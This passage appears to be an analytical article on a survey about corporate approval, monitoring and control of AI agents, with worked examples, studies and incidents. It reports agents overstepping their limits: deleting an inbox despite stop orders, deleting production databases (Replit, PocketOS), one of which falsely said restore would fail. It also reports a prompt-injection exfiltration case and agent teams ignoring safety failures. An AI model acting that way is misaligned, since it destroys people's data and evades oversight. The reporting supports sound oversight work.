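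### Smaller and larger companies

Responses differed most clearly by company size. At companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion, 90% of respondents said they needed a better approach, compared with 70% at companies above $5 billion. If Avanade did not weight the results, an overall figure of 87% means that about 85% of respondents, give or take five points for rounding, worked at the smaller companies.

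Some 3,060 respondents (85%) worked at the smaller companies and 540 at the larger ones, those above $5 billion. About 2,750 of the roughly 3,130 people who agreed worked at the smaller companies. Respondents from the larger companies were less than a sixth of the sample but a third of those who did not agree, about 160 of 470. If half of the respondents had come from the larger companies, and the agreement rate in each group had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 80%.

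The 87% therefore mostly describes companies in the smaller band, which are large by ordinary standards but are not the global banks and manufacturers that "large companies" may bring to mind. A sample with many smaller firms may be about right for estimating how many firms feel a need for better control, since there are more smaller firms. The largest companies should count for more in an estimate of how much of the world's corporate AI runs under controls that managers consider lacking, because each of them probably runs far more AI.

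Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 20 points, since a figure of 70% from a random sample of 540 people would have a margin of error of about four points. A likelier explanation is that the largest companies have better controls. They are more likely to have an internal audit department, a risk committee and data protection lawyers, and they can extend existing procedures to AI. Companies in the smaller band often have fewer of these resources. Avanade's 2025 survey, which covered only this band, found that many lacked a cohesive plan and were scattering "a little bit of AI" into many places. AI adopted this way is difficult to oversee because no single project is big enough to justify a control system, even though the projects together may need one.

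Other explanations are unrelated to the quality of controls. A manager at a company with 100,000 employees may assume that a central office handles AI governance, and so see no need for anything better. A manager who already fills in several forms for every new tool may take "a better way to approve" to mean more paperwork. The two groups may also differ in country, industry or rank. If many of the larger companies were banks, for example, the difference might reflect decades of financial regulation more than size.

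Decision-makers at larger companies agreed less often than those at smaller ones. If larger companies do have better controls, this counts against the strongest version of the objection, which is that good controls make managers more aware of what is missing and so more likely to ask for improvement.

The split also gives a minimum share of respondents whose companies have inadequate controls, if we assume that managers with adequate controls agree with the item at the same rate in both bands and that managers with inadequate controls agree at least as often. The rate among managers with adequate controls then cannot exceed 70%, because otherwise more than 70% of respondents at the larger companies would have agreed. In the table above, a rate of 70% corresponds to 57% of respondents working at companies with inadequate controls, and any lower rate corresponds to a higher share. The first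 assumption may well be false, however. AI governance is probably newer to the smaller companies, so even their satisfied managers may expect to improve it every few months, while satisfied managers at the largest companies may not want more of it. If 85% of the satisfied managers at smaller companies agreed with the item, as few as a third of respondents in that band could work at companies with inadequate controls.

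## Whether approval can be faster and control better

In the survey, 87% of respondents said that AI initiatives need faster authorization to stay competitive. Of those, 91% said that the approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI needs to be more effective. About 2,850 of the 3,600 respondents (79%) therefore wanted both. Pogorelec comments that the people who want a shorter sign-off are the same people who don't trust the sign-off.

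The item on control appears to be the one that 87% of the whole sample agreed with, although the article words it a little differently in the two places. If it is the same item, the answers divide like this:

| | Want better control | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| Want faster authorization | 79% | 8% |
| Don't | 8% | 5% |

The overlap is large mainly because most respondents agreed with each statement. Since 87% agreed with each, at least 74% had to agree with both. If the two answers were unrelated, 76% would have agreed with both, which is only slightly below the actual 79%.

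The bottom row is more informative. Roughly 60% of respondents who did not ask for faster authorization wanted better control (51% to 68%, allowing for rounding), compared with 91% of those who asked for it. A bad approval process may explain the difference, since it can be both slow and ineffective. For example, a manager might wait four months for a committee that never asks which records the agent can delete. Some respondents may also just agree with most statements.

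Only 26% of respondents named deploying AI as quickly as possible among their highest priorities, while 45% named strong governance, access controls and responsible use. So at least 61% wanted faster authorization without making the fastest possible deployment a top priority. The wording somewhat favored governance, because that option combined several respectable aims and the other sounds reckless. At least 42% of respondents wanted better control but did not put governance among their highest priorities.

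### Approving a project and approving an action

"Authorization" can mean project approval, which a company gives before an AI project starts, or action approval, which someone gives before a system takes a particular action. An "AI initiative" is a project, so the survey item on speed most naturally concerns project approval. The item on control concerns how AI gets used, which covers both kinds of approval. A respondent could, without contradiction, want the company to approve projects in days and to check an agent's payments more carefully.

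Much of the time that project approval takes may be spent waiting for a review, and a company can shorten that wait without examining proposals less closely. Suppose a committee meets once a month and spends an hour on each proposal. If proposals arrive evenly through the month, they wait about 15 days on average. Weekly meetings would cut the average wait to three or four days, and each proposal would still get its hour.

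The trade-off between speed and control is harder to avoid with action approval, because examining the actions takes up more of the time. A person who has to approve 300 actions before lunch can go faster only by spending less time on each one, unless the company reduces the number of actions or makes each one easier to judge.

### How a company approves, limits, records and stops an agent

A furniture retailer might want an AI agent to reschedule deliveries and compensate customers when one is late. The logistics team writes down what the agent is for, which data it needs, what it may do and the worst mistake it could plausibly make. Someone then rates the proposal's risk. A tool that drafts internal emails might need only a manager's signature, but this agent handles home addresses and money, so the proposal also goes to the security and legal teams. The reviewers name an employee who is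 responsible for the agent and approve a two-week trial in one city.

They should also decide at this stage how to stop the agent, as Suzuki advised in the talk that 日経ビジネス電子版 Special published. Suzuki added that people and companies remain accountable for what an agent does, and that nobody will accept "the AI did it" as an excuse.

Next, engineers limit what the agent can do. They give it its own account, which can read addresses and change delivery times but cannot see card numbers. They write a rule for each kind of action. The agent may move a delivery within the same week, must ask before paying more than $30, and may never delete a customer's record. They might also run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't affect other systems. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes are safe but take work to maintain because engineers have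 to configure each new capability.

The rules need to be in software that the agent can't override. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when told to stop. Yan built a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It checks every request against the user's rules, then forwards it, holds it for a person to review or blocks it. If several rules apply, the proxy applies the strictest one.

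Even a proxy can misjudge what a tool does. Yan's proxy used a language model to sort tools into categories such as spending or deleting. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a category, the proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and stopped 4% of the tools outside it. A company with a few dozen tools could have an employee check the categories by hand.

When the agent reaches an action that needs approval, it pauses and a reviewer decides. The approval should cover only the exact action the reviewer saw, so that an agent with permission to pay one customer $40 can't then pay $400. A refusal also needs a clear scope. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on software practitioners' accounts of how they oversee coding agents, concludes that permission systems should distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. Otherwise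 an agent refused permission to delete a file with one command could try another.

The company also logs each request, its details, its result and the name of anyone who approved it. The log should come from the software that carries out the actions, since the agent's own account may be wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows why a record of earlier steps matters. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file's name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who hasn't seen the earlier steps.

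Their monitor records which files came from which data, so it can recognize such a request. In tests it detected 89% of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of attacks that ended in harm fell from 43% to 5% for one agent.

An employee stops the agent by pausing its queue and withdrawing its account's access, which works even if the agent ignores messages. The log then shows which recent actions to reverse. It should also show unfinished ones, such as a delivery the agent has cancelled but not rebooked. Some stops can be automatic. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, switches from an automated check to manual approval if the agent can't make progress after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

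### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Under the Act, overseers should also stay aware of the temptation to rely on a system too much. Companies that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep its logs for at least six months.

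A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The retailer's delivery agent would probably not count as high-risk.

The other main texts are voluntary. To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a company needs a policy, defined responsibilities, risk assessments, monitoring and regular audits. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organizes similar work under the headings "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage", and includes having a way to override or switch off a system that behaves badly. Singapore's January 2026 guidance on AI agents is closer to the survey's subject. It advises companies to limit an agent's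 tools and data in advance, and to decide at which points a person must approve its actions, especially those that are irreversible or have serious consequences.

None of these texts requires companies to approve every action of every agent. The closest rule is in the AI Act, which in most cases requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. A company that lets AI work "without routine review" may therefore comply with all of these texts, provided it has thought about where review is needed.

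### What review costs

An invented example shows why a company might not want to review everything. An agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which would do harm. A review takes two minutes, and reviewers catch 80% of the harmful actions they see.

Reviewing every action would take 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, which is more than four people work in a day. It would stop 8 of the 10 harmful actions.

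Now suppose the company's rules mark 50 actions as high-risk, including 6 of the 10 harmful ones. Reviewers check all 50, plus a random 10% of the other 950 actions, which the system also holds for review. They catch 80% of the harmful actions they check, which include all 6 in the high-risk group and, on average, 10% of the other 4.

| Actions reviewed | Number | Time per day | Harmful actions stopped |
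|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 8.0 |
| High-risk only | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4.8 |
| High-risk and a random 10% of the rest | 145 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 5.1 |

The combined method saves about 85% of the time that full review takes, but lets through roughly three more harmful actions a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is, which could range from a sofa delivered on the wrong day to a leaked customer list.

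The random sample takes up most of the reviewers' time but stops only about one harmful action every three days, so it is mainly useful for measurement. Each harmful action found in the sample represents 12 or 13 among the supposedly low-risk actions, so finding ten in a month would suggest that about 125 had occurred. Without the sample, the company could not estimate how many harmful actions its rules were missing. If it wanted only the measurement, it could review the sample afterwards and avoid delaying 95 mostly harmless actions.

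The method depends heavily on the rules. If the 50 high-risk actions included only 2 of the harmful ones, the same five hours of work would stop about 2 a day.

### Whether reviewers notice harmful actions

The example assumes that reviewers catch 80% of harm however much they review. Anthropic found a far lower rate in a study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

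The testers refused about 17% of requests early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Researchers call this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes it partly to users having to get work done with the agent while also judging whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to.

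Human review added very little to the automated check in this experiment. The testers refused 6 commands that the check had allowed, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. But the testers had no project to protect, and someone responsible for a live database would probably be more careful. Anthropic, which published the result in support of its new default, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

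Reviewers did better in two smaller experiments. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven on average. However, this standard is broad enough to include phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed and few people would call harmful. The same group blocked 68% of the other six actions.

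Hossain and colleagues tested how the design of an approval request affects what people approve. They divided 80 volunteers among four designs, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the malicious requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 33%. The fourth design contained the same facts as the third but described their combined effect in one statement, for example that a file the agent wants to send contains raw invoice rows. With this design, people approved 24%. Because each design had only 20 people, chance could explain the last improvement.

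People took longer to decide when they had better information. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 seconds with the full log and 33 seconds with the combined statement. The combined statement is encouraging for a company that wants both speed and control, because it was faster than the log and at least no worse at preventing mistakes.

| Experiment | Bad requests shown to each person | Share refused |
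|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding testers | 1 in a session | 14% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined statement | 6 of 12 | 76% |

Part of the difference probably comes from how often something was wrong with a request. Someone who has just seen several suspicious requests is more likely to expect another than someone who has approved forty harmless ones. The experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, so comparing them can't prove this. Real use of agents at work should resemble Anthropic's experiment more than the other two, since harmful actions are presumably rare in both.

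If so, full review may stop less harm than selective review. In the worked example, selective review stopped 5.1 of the 10 harmful actions. Full review would stop fewer if fatigue lowered the reviewers' catch rate below 51%. At Anthropic's 13.6%, it would stop about 1 and take 33 hours. The comparison assumes that selective reviewers, with only 145 actions to check, would stay alert enough to catch 80% of the harmful ones, which nobody has shown.

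People also refuse harmless actions. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 8% of legitimate requests with the short description and 14% with the combined statement. At those rates, reviewers would wrongly refuse about 80 to 140 of the 990 harmless actions in the example each day. Half the requests in the study were malicious, so reviewers in the example would probably be less suspicious than the volunteers, but every wrong refusal delays somebody's work.

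Another problem besides fatigue is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can affect even someone who has plenty of time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

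Expertise helped but didn't solve the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a study of 223 health professionals, which similarly found that wrong AI advice made people less accurate than no advice did. Approving refunds is a different task from making medical judgements. But an agent that explains why a payment is correct is also giving its reviewer a suggestion, and the reviewer may find it easier to accept the explanation than to check the payment. This is a good reason for Hossain and colleagues' design, in which the request describes what an action would do and the reviewer judges whether it breaks the rules.

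Many users skip approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do to their files. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble.

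### Approval as a bottleneck, and control as a way to move faster

The managers who want faster authorization have a strong case. A bank that spends three months approving a better fraud model suffers three more months of fraud it could have stopped. That loss doesn't appear in any risk register, whereas a mistake by the model would be recorded as a specific, dated incident. Reviewers therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad project than delaying a good one. Slow approval may also weaken control, because employees who can't get permission in time may go ahead without it.

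Complaints about delay don't necessarily show that approval is too slow, though. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by the software company OneTrust said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. Some of those initiatives may have needed slowing. For example, reviewers who find that an agent can read every employee's salary are right to hold up the project.

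The opposing view is that clear controls make faster approval possible. Suppose the retailer's agent can pay a customer at most $30 without approval, and the payment system blocks unapproved payments beyond a total of $500 a day. The people who approve the project know the most it can lose in a day through these payments, so they don't need to imagine every way it might go wrong. When another team proposes a similar agent, the company already has the proxy, the log and the off switch, and only has to choose new limits.

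Anthropic offers some evidence that approval can be faster and control better. Its business customers who used the automated check submitted about 25% more batches of code changes than those who didn't. The health company Garner Health turned the check on for all 550 employees and no longer depends on manually maintained lists of permitted commands. But Anthropic picked its examples, teams that adopted the check may already have been more productive, and an increase in code doesn't always mean the code is better.

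Yan's experiment suggests that standing rules don't necessarily make approval faster or control better. Before the simulated day began, one group wrote four rules, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they chose whether the agent could act freely, had to ask or could never act. They received 11 requests for approval on average instead of 18, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time they spent writing the rules. They also blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 60% for people who had to review every action.

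The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left them to decide later. They then approved two-thirds of the actions that the user hadn't asked for. They may have felt that the rules already made them safe, though Yan did not test this. Some participants also joined the experiment after random assignment had ended. Since people write rules once, rules would probably save more over months than in one short session.

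A company can do better than these participants if someone is willing to decide firmly which actions its agents may take and which they may not. This is hard because whoever decides will get complaints from every team that is blocked and will be responsible for the results of whatever is allowed. Commercial products don't make it easier. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the agents it reviewed often make users choose between frequent requests and an automated reviewer they have little control over. A company that wants to treat a $30 payment differently from the deletion of a customer record may have to build part of the system itself.

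## Lost visibility, unapproved tools and unclear responsibility

Respondents also reported problems with AI at their own companies. Pogorelec gives six statistics, two of which cover only companies that deployed or scaled AI quickly.

| Problem | Share | Respondents covered |
|---|---|---|
| Security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems | 46% | At companies that moved fast |
| Loss of visibility, control or agent permissions | 25% | At companies that moved fast |
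| Staff use AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability | 45% | Apparently all |
| AI has confused who owns a decision | 37% | Apparently all |
| Staff use AI in ways the compliance team would not approve | 32% | Apparently all |
| Unapproved tools in use | 31% | Apparently all |

Pogorelec lists the last four figures straight after the first two and doesn't restate whom they cover.

Pogorelec doesn't report how many companies moved fast, so we can't tell what share of all respondents the 25% represents. If half of the 3,600 respondents worked at fast-moving companies, it would be 450 people, or about 13% of the sample. If a fifth did, it would be 180 people, or 5%.

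The 25% also combines several complaints. Loss of visibility means a company can't see what its AI is doing, and loss of control means the company can't limit, correct or stop it. "Loss of agent permissions" presumably means the company no longer knows what its agents can access. Taken literally, it could also mean that agents lost access they needed, which would be inconvenient rather than dangerous.

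Pogorelec writes in a subheading that companies that moved fast "are already losing track". The published results include no figure for slower companies, so they can't show that speed caused the problems. If 46% of slower companies also had compliance problems, speed would have made no visible difference.

Even a lower figure for slower companies would not by itself show that speed causes compliance problems, because companies that move fast probably run more AI. If every AI system had a 1.5% chance of causing a compliance problem in a year, a company with 40 systems would have about a 45% chance of at least one problem, and a company with 10 would have a 14% chance, even if both were equally careful. Still, managers at the fast companies may well have blamed speed themselves, and they saw what happened. It is also reasonable to guess that haste causes some of the problems, because people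 in a hurry skip steps, including those that keep an agent's access properly managed.

### How a company loses track of an agent's permissions

Security engineers try to follow a rule called least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its task requires, and only while the task lasts. Companies usually break this rule in small steps that each save someone time.

Suppose a hotel chain tests an agent that answers guests' questions about their bills. Nobody knows yet which records the agent will need, so an engineer gives it an account that can read and change everything in the booking system. Narrowing that access would take days of trial and error, and the pilot is only meant to last four weeks.

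The account comes with a token, a string of characters that software uses as a password. When the marketing team builds its own agent, the engineer gives the team the same token to avoid another request to the security department. The log now shows that the account changed a booking, but not which agent did it.

The engineer then takes another job. Nobody takes over the token, and it has no expiry date, so it keeps working. A year later a security analyst notices an account with access to every booking and no owner. Turning it off might break something at 300 hotels, and nobody knows what, so the analyst leaves it on. The chain has lost track of its agents' permissions, though nobody ever decided to give an agent permanent access to everything.

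The remedies are well known. The chain could have narrowed the access when the pilot ended, given each agent its own account and named an owner for each. An expiry date is probably the easiest protection, because it works even after everyone has forgotten the token. It will sometimes shut off an agent that the business depends on, but the business will then quickly find out who owns it.

Unneeded permissions are more dangerous in an agent than in older office software. A billing program with permission to delete bookings won't delete one unless a programmer wrote that instruction, made a mistake or let an attacker in. An agent chooses its own steps, so it may use any permission it has, including ones nobody meant to give it. For example, a coding agent that can read the files on an employee's computer can also read any access tokens in them, and a register of the agent's official permissions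 won't list those tokens.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It also told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he tried it and recovered the data.

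The code freeze was only an instruction. The agent could still access the live database, so the data was safe only if the agent followed the instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development, where programmers build and test changes, had deleted data from production, the live system that customers use. He called this unacceptable. Replit introduced automatic separation of the development and production databases, improved its tools for restoring earlier versions and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures, because an agent with no access to the live data can't delete it, even if it misreads or ignores its instructions.

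A second deletion, at PocketOS on 24 April 2026, shows how a forgotten token can defeat that kind of separation. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a password or token. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

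The agent needed a token for that and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane wrote that nobody there knew it could do anything else. In fact, it gave access to the company's whole Railway account. The agent sent one command, which deleted the production database and the backups stored beside it within nine seconds.

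The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

Crane put most of the blame on Cursor and Railway, and complained that every Railway token had unlimited power. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious, and the easiest route produced one with more access than the work required.

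Both accounts are partly right. Abdelwahab lists three kinds of token, which cover a customer's whole account, one workspace or one project. A fourth method, meant for outside apps, lets users grant specific permissions. Least privilege requires limiting both where a token works and what it can do there. Limiting a token to one project does only the first, so on this description, a token for managing the live project's web domains might still have been able to delete that project's data.

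Another missing control was a delay on deletions made by software. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, but a command sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and to backups, and said it would make clearer what each token allows. A volume can still be deleted by mistake, but someone now has two days to notice before Railway erases it.

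Crane also published the explanation the agent wrote when asked, and called it a confession. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible answer. Replit's agent was wrong even about the simple question of whether the data could be restored.

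Replit's customer was an entrepreneur running an experiment, and PocketOS is a small business, so neither resembles the companies in the survey. Larger companies have security staff to look for stray tokens, but they also have far more tokens to check.

### How unapproved tools spread

Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use at work without their employer's approval. Pogorelec quotes a Canadian healthcare manager who, when asked about uses of AI that the employer might not know about, admitted, "I do upload our business and company information to my AI app." The manager knew that the app was less secure than the company's main systems and said that blocking access doesn't work.

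The use of unapproved tools might start with a manager who has a report due on Friday. The company offers either no AI tool or one that can't handle long documents, and requesting a better one means filling out a form and waiting several weeks. An app on the manager's own phone is free and works immediately. At first the manager pastes in something harmless, then a paragraph of the report, then the spreadsheet behind it. The report is good and nothing bad happens. A colleague asks how the manager finished so quickly and installs the same app.

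By then the manager has a reason to keep quiet, because asking for permission would mean admitting what has already happened and perhaps losing the tool. The security department can block the app's website on office computers, but it can't monitor personal phones. Nobody there knows which documents have left the company, how long the app's supplier keeps them or whether anyone could have them deleted.

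Awareness training would do little for the Canadian manager, who says, "I understand the security implications." An approved tool that does the job as well would probably help more, because the manager would have no reason to use the unapproved one. The company could then set terms with the supplier for storing and deleting data.

The 31% who report unapproved tools and the 32% who believe AI is used in ways compliance would reject may be describing different problems. A recruiter might use the company's approved chatbot to rank job applicants, a use the compliance team never agreed to. Another employee might use an unapproved app to correct the spelling of a public announcement, which few people would object to. Between 32% and 63% of respondents reported at least one of the two problems, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

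Managers can report only the unapproved AI tools they know about or suspect, so a company that doesn't know what its staff use might truthfully report none and have hundreds. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey for the software company AvePoint, found that the share of organizations that did not know whether staff used unapproved generative AI had risen from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year.

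Shadow AI becomes more serious when the tool is an agent. Pasting a document into a chatbot discloses that document, but connecting an unapproved agent to a work email account may let it read every message and send new ones under the employee's name. The company's records would then not distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

### Who owns a decision

In the survey, 37% of respondents said AI has made it unclear who owns a decision. The owner of a decision must answer for it, and therefore needs the information and authority to change it. Companies had trouble with this long before AI, but automated systems divide up decisions in a particular way.

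For example, a wholesaler might sell to small shops on credit. A credit officer used to read each shop's accounts, apply the company's rules and sign the form. Now the finance director sets a rule that no shop may owe more than three months' purchases. A data team runs a model that sets each shop's limit within that rule. A salesperson sees the limit on a screen and accepts the order.

One shop goes bankrupt owing $80,000, two weeks after a local newspaper reported that it was closing. The finance director says the rule was for ordinary cases and somebody should have caught this one. The data team says the model worked as designed and nobody had asked for it to include news reports. The salesperson had seen the article, but the screen showed the order as approved, and salespeople have no authority to lower a limit.

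All of them are telling the truth. The director had authority but never saw the case. The data team could have changed the model but knew nothing about the shop. The salesperson had the information but no authority to act on it. The credit officer had both the information and the authority, but the company removed that job without giving all of it to anyone else.

The 45% who believe staff use AI output without checking it may partly be describing the same problem. The salesperson didn't check the credit limit because checking it wasn't part of the job. It helps to name one person who is responsible for the limits, and to let the salesperson pause an order and send it to them. Naming someone who can't see individual cases or change the result would only decide in advance who gets blamed.

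A dispute at Amazon shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility even after an investigation. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, was involved in a December 2025 disruption at AWS, the company's cloud computing business. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one cost-tracking service in one region.

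Amazon argues that an engineer with too much access could have caused the same disruption with any tool, or by hand. It is right about the missing control. But employees told the Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that the company treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved also did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Even if an engineer has used broad access with restraint for years, an agent that inherits it may not.

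"User error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions) that was broader than expected. The engineer used the role, but someone else may have configured it earlier, and another person may have decided that Kiro should share it. Amazon responded by changing its rules to require peer review for access to production. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by agents.

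### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, which can also make responsibility unclear. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model. Two of the tasks were to write software, and in both, a safety goal conflicted with a business goal.

In one, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 others, 28 of which were sepsis cases. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, so the average cost would be at least (27 × 4,000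 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to choose which to give up.

In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The researchers tested five Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the other two.

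The other task involved a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from the model's capability or a single test.

To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents. An agent with one module to write would finish it and might never run the whole program. Agents that saw a failure sometimes ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility.

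They then tried different ways of organizing the teams. The table gives each arrangement's improvement in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged across models by a regression. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in one task and, in the other, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
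| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Before dividing up the work, the project manager wrote the safety document, which set out what the complete system had to achieve. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable approach. The lead alone worked well on the sepsis task but barely helped on the recommender, while the document alone helped modestly on both.

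Several measures that companies often use with people did not reliably close the gap on the sepsis task. One was having agents review one another's work, in some versions with instructions to look for safety problems. Another was telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, which worked less well than making one agent responsible and letting it change the others' work.

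Diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis results fairly well. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing, the single agent's advantage fell from 24.1 points to 3.9. On the recommender it fell only from 12.4 to 10.4, so something else must account for most of that gap. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the differences in safety. The role of testing and fixing is less certain because the researchers did not assign it. The model that read the transcripts also had each program's performance results, which could have influenced what it recorded, although it had to support every finding with a quotation.

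The study is direct evidence for companies that run teams of agents, though it tested only Claude models on a few artificial tasks. It applies to human organizations by analogy. The researchers drew the idea from studies of people, including work in the 1960s by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. The resemblance makes the result believable, but it isn't enough to treat the agents as a model of an office.

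The coding agents in the ordinary teams couldn't message one another, and each had only its own part of the work. Employees talk to one another, remember past failures and worry about their reputations. Some of these differences should make them more willing than an agent to raise a problem outside their own job, though others, such as fear of annoying a superior, should make them less willing. A safety lead among agents gets its authority from a line in a prompt, and the other agents don't resent it, whereas a human safety lead needs the support of senior managers when a profitable project has to wait.

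One part of the result applies to people as well as agents. If eight people or eight agents each check their own module, and the fault appears only when the modules run together, nobody will find it until somebody tests the whole system. The wholesaler's rule, model and sales screen each worked on its own. A large company could test whether naming an owner would help human teams as much as it helped agents on the sepsis task. It could name an owner for AI decisions in half of its departments and count the errors that each half catches.

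## How far the survey's answers can be trusted

The survey's percentages all come from 3,600 people's answers about their own companies. Anyone who treats the percentages as facts about large companies is assuming that these people resemble other decision-makers, know what their companies' AI does, and would have given much the same answers to differently worded questions.

### Whether the respondents represent large companies

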